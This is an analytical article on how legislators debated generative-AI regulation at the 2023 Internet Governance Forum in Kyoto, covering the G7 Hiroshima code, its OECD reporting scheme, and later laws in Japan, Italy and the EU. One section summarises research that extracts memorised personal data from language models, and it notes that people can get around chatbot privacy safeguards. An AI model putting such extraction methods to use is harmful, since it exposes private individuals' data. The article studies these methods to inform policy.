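# Generative AI regulation at the Parliamentary Track of the 2023 Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto

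## The forum, its programme for legislators, and AI policy in October 2023

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups discuss internet policy. It has no power to make rules. The eighteenth forum took place in Kyoto from 8 to 12 October 2023. Members of parliament from 38 countries attended its Parliamentary Track, a programme for legislators that included a session on regulating artificial intelligence. ChatGPT had then been public for less than a year. The G7 governments, chaired by Japan, were drafting their first common rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or code, and Japan's prime minister came to Kyoto to present that work. The G7 chose to make these rules voluntary.

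### What the IGF can and cannot decide

The forum goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit that ended in Tunis in 2005. In paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, reproduced in *The Mandate of the IGF* by the civil liberties group IP Justice, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a new forum for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue". In the multistakeholder approach, governments make policy together with companies, engineers, academics and civil society. Under paragraph 77, which the internet-industry site CircleID quotes, the IGF has "no oversight function", replaces no existing organisation and is a "non-binding process". Participants' recommendations take effect only if a ministry, a company or a parliament later adopts them.

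The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) administers the forum's secretariat, which is based in Geneva and, according to ITU's *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, is funded by donations. The Secretary-General appoints an advisory group that draws up the programme and a Leadership Panel that gives strategic advice. A different government hosts the forum each year. The Kyoto meeting was large even by the forum's standards. The IGF (2023) counted 11,145 registrations, 6,279 people on site and 355 sessions.

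For its first twenty years, the forum also operated under a temporary mandate. At the opening ceremony in Kyoto, Li Junhua, the head of UN DESA, reminded participants that the General Assembly would review the mandate in 2025 and asked them to consider whether the forum had delivered on it (IGF, 2023, captions). The WSIS+20 outcome document made the IGF a permanent UN forum (CADE, *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*), and member states adopted the document by consensus on 17 December 2025 (ITU, *WSIS+20 Review*).

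### A programme for members of parliament

The Internet Governance Forum cannot make laws, which gives it a reason to invite legislators. Its programme for them began with a single parliamentary roundtable at the 2019 and 2020 annual meetings. In 2021 and 2022 the organisers ran what they called an extended track, with activities both during the meeting and in the months before it.

In 2023 the programme ran at the regional forums (IGF, 2023). African and European legislators discussed digital cooperation in Tampere, Finland, in June. Legislators from Asia and the Pacific met in Brisbane in August, and African legislators met in Abuja in September. AI regulation was on the agenda in Brisbane and Abuja, along with data protection, cybersecurity and disinformation, so some of those who travelled to Kyoto may well have debated it only weeks earlier.

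UN DESA organised the Kyoto track with the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, and the IGF secretariat supported them. Over 70 parliamentarians took part, in person or online, from 38 countries and the European and Pan-African Parliaments. This was a respectable turnout for a side programme, but 38 countries are about a fifth of the UN's membership, and the legislators had no mandate to speak for the others.

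The organisers chose "Shaping digital trust for the internet we want" as the theme and explained it in a concept note, the IGF's *Shaping Digital Trust for the Internet We Want* (2023). The note has the following timetable, which the organisers still called indicative:

| Kyoto time | Session | What the organisers asked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October, 11:15–12:45 | Session 1, on data | How can countries protect personal data and still support a global digital economy? |
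| 8 October, 13:45–15:15 | Session 2, on AI | How can law help people develop AI in a trusted way while fostering innovation? |
| 9 October, 15:15–16:45 | Roundtable | How can regulators build capacity and keep up with technology? |
| 9 October, 17:00–18:30 | Session 3, on disinformation | How can governments hold platforms and users to account? |

Before the first session, the secretariat and ICANN offered legislators an introduction to the domain name system, the internet's address book, which ICANN coordinates.

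The organisers worried that AI governance was falling further behind innovation, and wanted policy and legislation that would "anticipate and respond quickly" without discouraging developers. This approach appears in the roundtable's questions as agile governance, meaning rules that lawmakers can revise as the technology changes. The concept note never uses the term "generative AI", but its warning about believable content produced at large scale and low cost clearly refers to it. The organisers aimed to update legislators on current AI practice, explore how AI could be safe, fair, accountable, transparent, interpretable and in line with human values, and finish with a formal text of recommendations for parliaments.

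The brief for the AI session was broad, and none of its four questions was about whether legislators should choose a binding law or a voluntary code, or who should enforce either. The track's web page describes the session with the same paragraph about disinformation that it uses for the disinformation session, probably because of a copying error. The paragraph does fit the concerns of many officials that autumn, who thought first of fake images and text when they considered the harms of generative AI.

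The legislators' conclusions went into their own output document. The IGF (2023) lists it separately from the Kyoto IGF Messages, which it treats as its primary outcome. The Messages summarise points from the forum's more than 300 sessions. Li hoped that both documents would contribute to the Global Digital Compact, a set of digital principles that UN member states were due to agree in 2024.

### The Hiroshima AI Process, May to October 2023

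The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. Its leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023, according to the G7 Research Group's *2023 Hiroshima Summit*. In their communiqué of 20 May, they told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The passage, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reprinted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), suggests discussing governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation from abroad, and responsible use. The leaders wanted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI to help.

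The ministers reported midway, after a one-hour video meeting on 7 September. In their statement (G7, 2023), they endorsed an OECD survey of the risks and opportunities that members saw in generative AI, and committed to writing guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. They also published ten draft principles, which already contained most of what the G7 later adopted, including safety measures before release, public reporting of a model's limits, security controls and watermarks. Each government could apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments or both.

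Prime Minister Fumio Kishida brought this unfinished work to Kyoto on 9 October. According to the IGF (2023) summary, he spoke at a high-level session on AI that began at 11:00, and the other speakers included executives from Google and Meta. The legislators had held their own AI session the afternoon before, and their roundtable took place a few hours after Kishida's session. In the official translation of his speech, *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023), Kishida compares generative AI to the internet in importance and promises public money for computing services, foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and adoption by smaller firms. The risks he names are sophisticated fake images and disinformation, and the remedy he singles out is technology that can prove who originated a piece of information.

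Kishida then said that principles for all AI actors would come by the end of the year. The principles and code for developers were more urgent and had to be ready for an online G7 summit that autumn. He said the G7 would use the forum to hear views from outside the group, including those of the Global South, and would lead in making rules that could benefit the whole international community.

It is doubtful that the G7 could still take in much at that stage. On 30 October, eighteen days after the forum closed, the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed the finished guiding principles and code and called on developers to commit to the code. Between September and October, the drafters had added an eleventh item on training data, personal data and intellectual property, but the ministers had already announced in September that they were still working on copyright and data protection. The drafters had also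 added incident reporting and put "content authentication and provenance mechanisms" ahead of watermarking, which matches Kishida's remark about proving origins. The leaders did not mention Kyoto in their statement or in the code, and nothing in these texts links any of the changes to the forum or its legislators.

### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* gives general guidance, and its accompanying *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions. Under the code, developers should test their systems before and after release, using both their own testers and independent ones. They should monitor systems in use for vulnerabilities and misuse, publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new release,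 share information about incidents with other developers and governments, and disclose how they manage risk. They should also protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. The remaining actions concern safety research, work on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and copyright.

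The drafters went into most detail on testing. They asked developers to examine whether a system could make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help attackers find and exploit software flaws, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy itself or train other models. The list also includes bias, privacy, disinformation and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". It was far-sighted for October 2023 and covered much more than the fake images and disinformation that Kishida had spoken of in Kyoto.

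The code's obligations are much weaker than its list of risks suggests. The G7 describes the code as "voluntary guidance", and developers are to attend to the listed risks "as appropriate". The one apparent limit is that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but the drafters did not define "substantial" or name anyone to judge it. They presented the code as a stopgap for developers to follow while governments work out "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". That clause is the most important one for a member of parliament because it leaves the question of binding law to national legislatures.

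### From a code to a reporting system, 2024 to 2026

The G7 had promised in the code to look for ways to monitor it, and Italy took this up when it chaired the group in 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to develop a monitoring mechanism, in line with a ministerial declaration of 15 March that year. The OECD piloted the mechanism with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it on 7 February 2025.

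Organisations answer a questionnaire that follows the code's eleven actions, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains, and the OECD publishes the answers online so that outsiders can compare them. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that a listing is not an endorsement or certification. The answers are each company's own account, but they can still be useful because journalists and regulators can hold a company to what it publishes about its testing.

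Participation grew slowly. Nineteen organisations published answers in April 2025, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026). The total was 25 in February 2026, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026), and was still 25 on 4 May, according to the count in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

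On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which replaced an entirely free-text form with a mix of multiple-choice and written answers. It has separate questions for those who train models, those who build applications and those who only deploy them. The OECD (2026) aimed the new version especially at small and medium-sized firms and announced more than 50 pledges. By 2 October, 31 organisations had published reports under it. Submissions stay open all year, so the remaining pledges may still be fulfilled, but the 1 September deadline for inclusion in the OECD's next analysis had passed.

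The pledges show how the scheme has changed. The OECD (2026) list from the launch includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with the retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic are not on it, although Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names both among the organisations that reported in the first round. They may have filed since, but a code for "the most advanced AI systems" loses much of its purpose if the developers of those systems leave the scheme, even if deployers join.

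Governments have joined more readily, perhaps because joining requires less of them. The Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the process, started in May 2024 and had 70 members by August 2026, including the EU. In March 2026 it announced an action plan of workshops, seminars and comparisons between national frameworks.

The G7 still builds on the Hiroshima process. After a meeting of digital ministers on 20 October 2026, the French chair named it as a foundation for cooperation on the most capable models and listed the OECD questionnaire among the existing tools that governments could use, as 春夏冬 reported. Three weeks later, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), signed by six heads of state and government and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, listed the process among the earlier efforts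 it built on. Canada and France were the only G7 members among the signatories listed on 9 November; Japan was absent, though the declaration remained open to others. The signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by national authorities, along with oversight by those authorities and independent external evaluation of the systems. The declaration is only a pledge, but its commitments are firmer than anything the 2023 code asked of developers.

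## The session on AI regulation, 8 October 2023

The legislators discussed AI on the afternoon of 8 October, the day before Kishida's speech and three weeks before the G7 published its code. Three of their five panellists came from companies. James Hairston headed international policy at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Nicola Morini Bianzino was chief technology officer of the consultancy EY, and Genie Sugene Gan ran government affairs at the cybersecurity firm Kaspersky. The other two were Cedric Frolick, a member of South Africa's parliament, and Eliamani Laltaika, a judge of the High Court of Tanzania. Laltaika was probably a late addition, since *18º Foro para la Gobernanza de Internet (IGF 2023)* (2023), a briefing book for Mexican senators by the Centro de Estudios Internacionales Gilberto Bosques, includes a programme that lists only the other four.

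The record of the debate, the Internet Governance Forum's *Facilitating trustworthy innovation* (2023), is a set of uncorrected captions that garble several names and attribute Frolick's closing statement to Gan. The moderator, Prateek Sibal of UNESCO, began by suggesting that the choice between regulation and innovation was a false dilemma. Nobody on the panel argued for having no rules, but the panellists disagreed about what the rules should cover and how soon parliaments should write them.

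### What the panellists wanted from regulation

Hairston had come from what he called a listening tour, where OpenAI had found that governments' worries differed greatly from place to place. He therefore expected countries to set different rules for different sectors, such as health, law and finance, but he wanted global cooperation on the most capable systems. Sibal pressed him to name the harms he had in mind and the specific regulation OpenAI was calling for. Hairston referred the legislators to system cards, in which OpenAI describes the harms it has tested a product for, and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the company had helped set up.

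This didn't really answer the question. A legislator can learn a good deal about a model's dangers from a system card, but in 2023 OpenAI decided for itself what to test and what to publish, and Hairston didn't name any law that should require it to do either.

Gan worried more about bad laws than about a lack of them. Regulators everywhere were behind, she said, and legislators in that position tend to overreact to the headlines. Since they could not write a new rule for every new product, she argued that they should base rules on values, which stay constant. Her model was Japan, which had adopted seven human-centred principles, including privacy, security and innovation, and applied them through several laws instead of one AI law. She cited its act on digital platforms, which requires large online shops to disclose how they rank search results.

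Her more concrete advice was to give developers incentives, tailor requirements to each industry, and make sure that the rules covered both general-purpose systems trained on large amounts of open data and systems involved in decisions that carry serious responsibility and risk. The appeal to values is less useful to someone drafting rules. Japan's list includes both privacy and innovation, which conflict whenever a developer wants to train a model on people's personal data.

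Frolick described how a parliament can handle such a conflict. South Africans have a right to privacy and a right of access to information. Parliament has passed a law on personal information, which a regulator enforces, and it must also legislate for access so that one right "doesn't trump the other one". His own test for any AI system was whether it helped with poverty, inequality and unemployment. He said few people would use a system that did not serve those it was meant for.

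### Regulating the technology or its effects

Morini Bianzino thought that legislators were about to regulate something they had not understood. He argued that AI is a family of technologies that can behave very differently from one another. A face scan stored on a phone is a record that somebody can look up, but a large language model, in his account, keeps no such record of what it learned from. He therefore thought data protection law suited face scans but not generative AI, and compared applying it to generative AI with applying road regulations to aircraft. For generative AI, he argued, legislators should look at what the system does.

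Sibal asked whether anyone really regulates a technology, as opposed to its impact on society, and speakers from the floor responded. A senator from Mexico agreed with Morini Bianzino and compared AI to a gun, which a hunter may own but is punished for using to kill someone. Mexico, he said, already punished people who used the internet for financial crime or discrimination. But the comparison works against him, because Mexico and most other countries also restrict who may own guns and which kinds are allowed, since punishing the killer comes too late for the victim. The senator partly conceded this when he said that "certain things" about guns could be regulated.

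A second Mexican senator, who chaired the Senate's equality commission, began with the victims of online abuse. She said that women had killed themselves after such abuse, and that Mexico had already legislated against digital and media violence against women. She wanted platforms to commit to not normalising it. This approach also regulates effects, but it places a duty on the company as well as the abuser, and her colleague had not mentioned companies. A legislator from Guatemala likewise described starting with the protection of minors, and said that a cybersecurity act was close to approval there.

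The chair of the Nigerian assembly's ICT committee recalled that cloud computing had once frightened people too. He wanted parliaments to accommodate AI and "fix issues as they come". A member from Cameroon asked whether legislators were acting on a real benefit or out of fear of the unknown. Both had a point about panic, but fixing issues as they come is sensible only if the first failures are small. Frolick replied with an example of a large failure. He asked what would happen if advanced military technology that used AI fell into the wrong hands, and how a country could protect its internal security without having decided beforehand what to allow.

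The Italian speaker focused on rights. He called the technology stupid and said that human behaviour made the difference, which might have put him on the first Mexican senator's side, but he concluded that countries should adopt something like the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. He also defended Europe, which was then still negotiating its AI Act, for legislating early. Morini Bianzino answered that start-ups would move to London, the United States or India, and that he just clicked "okay" on the privacy notices on European websites. Sibal replied that one should improve a broken regulation, not throw it out.

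The two sides' positions were closer than they sounded. Hairston's own example, testing a model for harms before release, is a rule about the technology aimed at its effects, and it's hard to see how else a government could prevent a serious harm. The legislators who wanted to punish only misuse never said how they would deal with a system whose misuse was foreseeable.

### Laltaika's case for legislating at once

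Laltaika spoke as a judge, who has to decide cases whether or not parliament has acted. He said judges give great respect to anything parliament has written on a subject, but when it has written nothing, the common-law tradition lets them reason for themselves and draw on rulings from courts anywhere in the world. He asked the legislators why they would leave judges that freedom when they could legislate.

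If a parliament puts off a law on AI, judges will still end up making the rules, one dispute at a time and partly from foreign material.

The rest of his argument was less rigorous. He told members that they did not need to understand all of AI and could begin with a few problems that affected their people. He said that no act of parliament is "silly", and that members could change a law that turned out badly because that was their job. He also said that something without a law behind it is unlawful, which reverses the usual common-law rule that people may do what no law forbids. Repealing a bad law is also rarely as easy as he suggested, because people organise businesses and jobs around it, and a parliament that took years to pass it may take years to return to it. A Gambian member said that parliamentarians "do not legislate what they do not know", and that laws come from a need in society.

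Laltaika replied to the member from Cameroon that law can permit and facilitate as well as prohibit. A country could welcome AI investors on condition that they train local engineers, or legislate to support women in science and engineering. Several African speakers liked this framing, including a young Tanzanian member who said she used ChatGPT. The captions record applause for her, Laltaika, Frolick and a Ugandan member, but not for any individual company speaker.

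Morini Bianzino had doubted whether politicians knew what people wanted, given how much privacy people already give up to their phones. Frolick replied that people vote for parties and candidates who ask them for a mandate, and that this gives members the right to speak for them and make rules. The phone example is weak evidence of what law people would prefer, since they may accept the terms only because the phone is useless without them.

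### Amending existing laws or passing one AI act

Laltaika told the members they could either add to existing laws or pass a whole AI act. An amendment to the education act might encourage students to learn about AI while forbidding them to hand in essays that it wrote. A new section in the data protection act could cover personal information. Novelists were complaining that companies had fed their books to generative AI, so legislators could use intellectual property law to provide for sharing the benefits. They could also amend cybercrime law. He didn't choose between the two approaches, and urged members to talk to their lawyers and produce something.

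Sarah Opendi, a member of Uganda's parliament, argued that Uganda needed legislation specific to AI. She said that amending one act after another would not work because AI reaches into health, education, agriculture and other fields. She was also worried about children, about machines taking over people's roles and about disruption to values and cultures in a country where, she said, three quarters of the population is under 35.

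Laltaika and Opendi both started from the fact that AI cuts across sectors. Laltaika concluded that parliaments already had many of the relevant laws and could add to them, while Opendi saw this as a reason not to amend them one by one. Amendments work better when the harm is an old one in a new form, such as a student cheating or a company mishandling records. They work poorly for a general-purpose model, because a developer may release it before anyone knows which sector it will affect. An education ministry, for example, will not test such a model for its usefulness to hackers. A single act can assign that testing to someone, but its drafters must then define AI, which Sibal warned was complicated and needed care.

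The Gambian member gave an example of the first route. His country had not yet enacted its cybercrime legislation, so parliament had widened the definition of computer systems in the communications act of 2009. This is a quick fix, but it relies on an act that predates generative AI and was not designed for it. Another member, whose country is unclear from the captions, wanted something in between, a short law specific to AI that would not try to cover everything. He was concerned about what would happen once AI learned from data produced by other AI.

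For some parliaments neither route was fully open. Mexican senators were seeking to amend article 73 of the constitution to give Congress the power to legislate on AI, according to MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023), published a week before the session. The Tanzanian member said that her parliament had no standing committee on science and technology and that responsibility for the field was split between ministries. Namibia's speaker was more concerned with the public than with parliament. He said that people in his region were losing jobs to AI because nobody had trained them to work with it.

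### African training data and the language gap

A Ghanaian member asked OpenAI how an AI farming tool trained on data tailored to a farm in Texas could help a farmer in Ghana. He also asked how the company was working with African data providers.

Hairston replied that OpenAI had trained its models largely on the English-language part of the web, and that the models did worse in less widely spoken languages and dialects. He said this had to change, "full stop". He described a pilot project with the government of Iceland, whose language has few speakers and little text online, and invited governments to test OpenAI's tools and report where they failed. He also mentioned a new programme for collecting public input on how AI should behave, and a network of outside experts who would try to make the models fail. Sibal suggested that OpenAI might also give attention and resources to Masakhane,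 a community of researchers who build datasets in African languages.

The admission was useful, but Hairston had answered a slightly different question. English is Ghana's official language, and a Ghanaian farmer could ask ChatGPT a question in perfect English and still get advice suited to Texan soil, machinery and prices. Better translation won't fix that. Somebody has to collect data on Ghanaian farms, and then Ghana has to legislate on who owns the data and on what terms a foreign company may use it.

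The live translation failed while Laltaika was speaking a language that appears in the captions as "somewhat Healy". It was almost certainly Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers.

Ghana's government has continued to work on the subject. Digital Watch's *Leave No One Behind* (2023) lists Samuel Nartey George as a speaker at another session in Kyoto, and he has since become Ghana's minister responsible for technology. In 2025 he argued that the solutions to Accra's problems "do not reside in Barcelona or Paris" (TechAfrica News, 2025). ITWeb Africa's *Ghana champions Africa's AI future* describes continuing work on locally relevant datasets and reports his view that data is a national asset which Ghana should control.

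### Whether anyone can find personal data in a language model

Morini Bianzino based his case against data rules on the claim that legislators who trained a language model on their own data would "never be able to find it" afterwards. He challenged them to try, and put the chance of seeing one's Social Security number at one in a billion.

Researchers already had evidence against this in 2023. In 2021, a team extracted training text, including personal information, from the language model GPT-2. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) recount this in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* and report their own experiment on Pythia, a family of open models. They picked out 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from Pythia's training text, then gave the models the words that came just before each item. The largest model they tested completed 13.6% of the items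 exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses far more often than phone numbers.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) think that tests of this sort exaggerate the problem, because a model can often guess an email address it hasn't memorised if the preceding words include the person's name and employer. They tested three models in 32 languages and found that nearly all the successes came from prompts with strong hints. Without such hints, the success rate fell almost to zero. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also supports Morini Bianzino, since it reports finding no personal information in the outputs classed as memorised.

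But guessing can't explain everything. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) excluded every address that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name. Models of up to 671 billion parameters still retained some of the others, although they seldom gave them when asked. A model's everyday answers are therefore a poor guide to what it retains. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.2 on 28 public figures. The model gave a precise birthday every time, and a consistent email or home address in more than half of cases. Consistent answers may still be wrong, and famous people's details appear on many web pages, so an ordinary person is probably at much lower risk.

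Most people's details are hard to get out of a model, but Morini Bianzino was wrong to say "never", and nothing in this research supports the figure of one in a billion. A legislator who believed him would have overlooked the people most exposed, including judges and politicians.

The Ghanaian member had meanwhile asked what to do about AI that draws on data from several places and reaches conclusions about a person that no human could have reached before. Hairston replied that OpenAI worked to stop its tools from giving out personal information and admitted that people could engineer ways around the safeguards, but did not address inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, have since argued that researchers pay too much attention to memorised text. They consider it more urgent that models can infer private facts from harmless-looking material, or gather scattered details about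 someone into one answer. This partly vindicates Morini Bianzino, because the harm lies in what the system does. But the harm also depends on the data the system can reach, so a law would need rules about data as well as actions.

### Japan's 2025 act and later laws elsewhere

Gan's description of Japan was correct in 2023. The country had dealt with AI through existing laws such as the Copyright Act, supplemented by non-binding guidelines (Hogan Lovells, 2025). This changed when the upper house passed an AI bill on 28 May 2025 (The Japan News, *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025). The law's main purpose is promotion, as reflected in its official English title, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025).

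The act set up a headquarters for AI strategy, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and requires the government to adopt a national plan. According to a summary by the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025), it also provides for guidelines in line with international standards, and under article 16 the state investigates cases of risk and gives guidance to businesses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* says legislators deliberately left out strict rules and penalties because Japan was behind other large economies in private investment in AI and wanted to attract more. The government's outline, published by Japanese Law Translation, presents the act as working alongside existing laws. Companies that break the rules in Japan are therefore still mostly dealt with under the older laws that Gan had in mind.

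Japan may add safety requirements and penalties to its AI act. On 11 November 2026 a working group in the Cabinet Office discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of capability to take safety measures and let the state issue orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). A week later the group narrowed the draft to systems that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism. It would also cover foreign providers, and penalties would apply only to those who failed to report or disobeyed an order, 日本時事新聞 reported. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to amend the act along these lines, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

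The bill is still an outline. It would apply to systems based on what they can do, as Morini Bianzino wanted, and would focus on the most capable models, as Hairston did. It also includes penalties, which neither had asked for.

Italy's parliament used both of Laltaika's routes in September 2025, when it passed Law No. 132, a single national act on AI that also amended older statutes. Under the revised penal code, anyone who harms a person by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or voices of them without their consent can go to prison for one to five years. The revised copyright law protects a work made with the help of AI only if it results from the author's own intellectual effort.

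Ghana is at an earlier stage. It launched a ten-year AI strategy in 2022, but a new government shelved it to write another, according to CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025). TechAfrica News reported that by November 2025 Ghana had introduced an Emerging Technologies Bill, which would cover AI, blockchain and internet-connected devices in one law.

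## The roundtable and the sessions on data and disinformation

Laltaika had urged the legislators to pass laws at once. Their roundtable the next afternoon, 9 October, was about how a parliament that takes years to pass a law can keep up with technology that changes in months. The moderator, the Swiss government official Thomas Schneider, said that a Swiss law takes about five years, and another five if voters reject the first version in a referendum. He asked whether parliaments could pass something like beta versions of laws and keep adapting them. Three legislators answered him, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *The Role of Parliamentarians in Shaping a Trusted Internet Empowering All People* (2023).

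### The opening statements

Jeehan Mahmood, a member of parliament from the Maldives, spoke for the IPU. She named AI as one of its three concerns, along with online violence and election interference, and asked how lawmakers, engineers and civil society could build a framework for AI that the public would trust.

Tomoko Ukishima, who chaired the committee of Japan's lower house that deals with telecommunications, told the legislators that the G7's digital ministers had discussed the track's three topics that year. She called the track a valuable opportunity to bring more people's views into the Hiroshima process. The G7's draft principles had been public for a month by then, but nobody at the roundtable commented on them. Brando Benifei, of the European Parliament, said only that the Hiroshima process was very important.

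Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel. He said that engineers had a duty to explain to legislators how their systems work and how they fail, and that legislators should focus on outcomes. He called the current fascination with AI and large language models "in some sense a distraction" from how people use these systems and what harm results. Morini Bianzino had said much the same the day before. Cerf was also an executive at Google, and both men's employers had a commercial interest in what legislators chose to regulate, but Benifei had no such interest and agreed with Cerf.

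### Three ways for a slow parliament to keep up

Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a professor of AI and law and a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, advised every parliament without a draft AI law to start one now, because her country had spent almost ten years on its data protection law and parliaments could not know when they would need a law on AI. In the meantime, she wanted regulators to run sandboxes and legislators to use the results to improve the draft.

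A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company tests a product while the regulator applies some requirements more flexibly. Laura Tresca of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee had explained the idea at the session on data, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Governing Data* (2023). She proposed an international sandbox because data crosses borders and laws may differ between countries. She also told legislators to test their ideas before legislating.

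Al-Abdulkarim's version is easier to set up, because Tresca's would require regulators from several countries to agree on which rules to relax. Tresca also did not say who would be liable if a test harmed people abroad. Both versions work best for products with a narrow purpose. A regulator can learn from a few hundred patients that a medical chatbot gives bad advice, but not what millions of people will do with a general-purpose model.

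Sumana Shrestha, who had been in Nepal's parliament for eight months, doubted that her country could monitor large technology companies. She said that educated people were leaving and that Nepal had good policies but nobody to staff the bodies that should carry them out. She therefore wanted global minimum standards, for example on protecting children, which each country would adapt to its own conditions.

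She did not say who would write or enforce these standards. Al-Abdulkarim gave the closest example, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 states had adopted and which she had helped draft in a group of about 24 experts. The recommendation shows that states can agree on a text, but it isn't binding, and Al-Abdulkarim advised countries to select the principles that were important to them. If each country can choose which parts to apply, the text does not set a minimum standard.

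Shrestha said that in emergencies Nepal's government can issue a law that lasts 60 days while parliament prepares a replacement. She added that the government had banned cryptocurrency because "we didn't understand what it was". She meant the ban as an example of the tools available, but it is also a good example of the overreaction that Gan had warned against.

Benifei, by contrast, argued for taking time at the start. A special committee of the European Parliament had studied AI for more than a year before members began legislating, and he thought parliaments that decide under electoral pressure make mistakes they later have to correct. He wanted firm law where national rules would otherwise split a market, and softer frameworks or executive measures, with some parliamentary scrutiny, where the rules had to change quickly. He also told legislators to plan for enforcement from the beginning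 and to remember that the companies they consult have vested interests.

This is sound advice for the European Parliament, which, unlike Nepal, has the staff for a year of study and a market that companies don't want to lose.

Digital Watch's *IGF2023 Daily #2* (2023) noted that speakers at the roundtable repeatedly called for agile governance. Al-Abdulkarim meant experiments, Shrestha meant temporary laws and Benifei meant soft law. In each case, regulators or ministers would act quickly and parliament would follow. Only Al-Abdulkarim proposed a way to make parliaments themselves faster. She used AI tools in her own legal research and recommended that members use them to summarise and compare laws.

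### Cerf's advice and the EU AI Act

Benifei, then one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that legislators should generally focus on how people use a technology and regulate the technology itself only as an exception. He thought this would make laws more future-proof.

The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and based it on uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

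- **Unacceptable risk:** The EU bans practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High risk:** Developers must meet detailed requirements for systems that, for example, score exams, sort job applications, assess borrowers or assist in surgery.
- **Limited risk:** Companies have duties of openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
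- **Minimal or no risk:** The act adds no requirements for these systems, which are the majority.

A program that sorts holiday photos and one that ranks job applicants may work in much the same way, but only the second is high-risk. Cerf had asked for this distinction.

During the negotiations, however, Parliament and the EU's member governments added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, including the large language models behind ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, the act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists providers' duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of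 the most advanced models must also address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The 2024 text presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of how the model is used.

Benifei's exception therefore covers the systems that the legislators in Kyoto worried about most. The exception makes sense because a bank or hospital that builds on a general-purpose model usually can't inspect the model's training data or remove a dangerous ability. If legislators followed Cerf's advice strictly, nobody would have to deal with such an ability until someone used it. A looser version of the advice is still defensible, because the EU imposed these duties to prevent harmful outcomes. But legislators needed to know a good deal about large language models to write the duties, so the models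 were hardly a distraction.

The evidence that rules about uses are more future-proof is also weak, because a list of uses goes out of date too. The Commission's proposal needed a new chapter before it became law. In 2026, the EU had to add a ninth banned practice because the original eight did not specifically cover "nudification" apps. The new ban applies to AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

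### The act's delays and its state in late 2026

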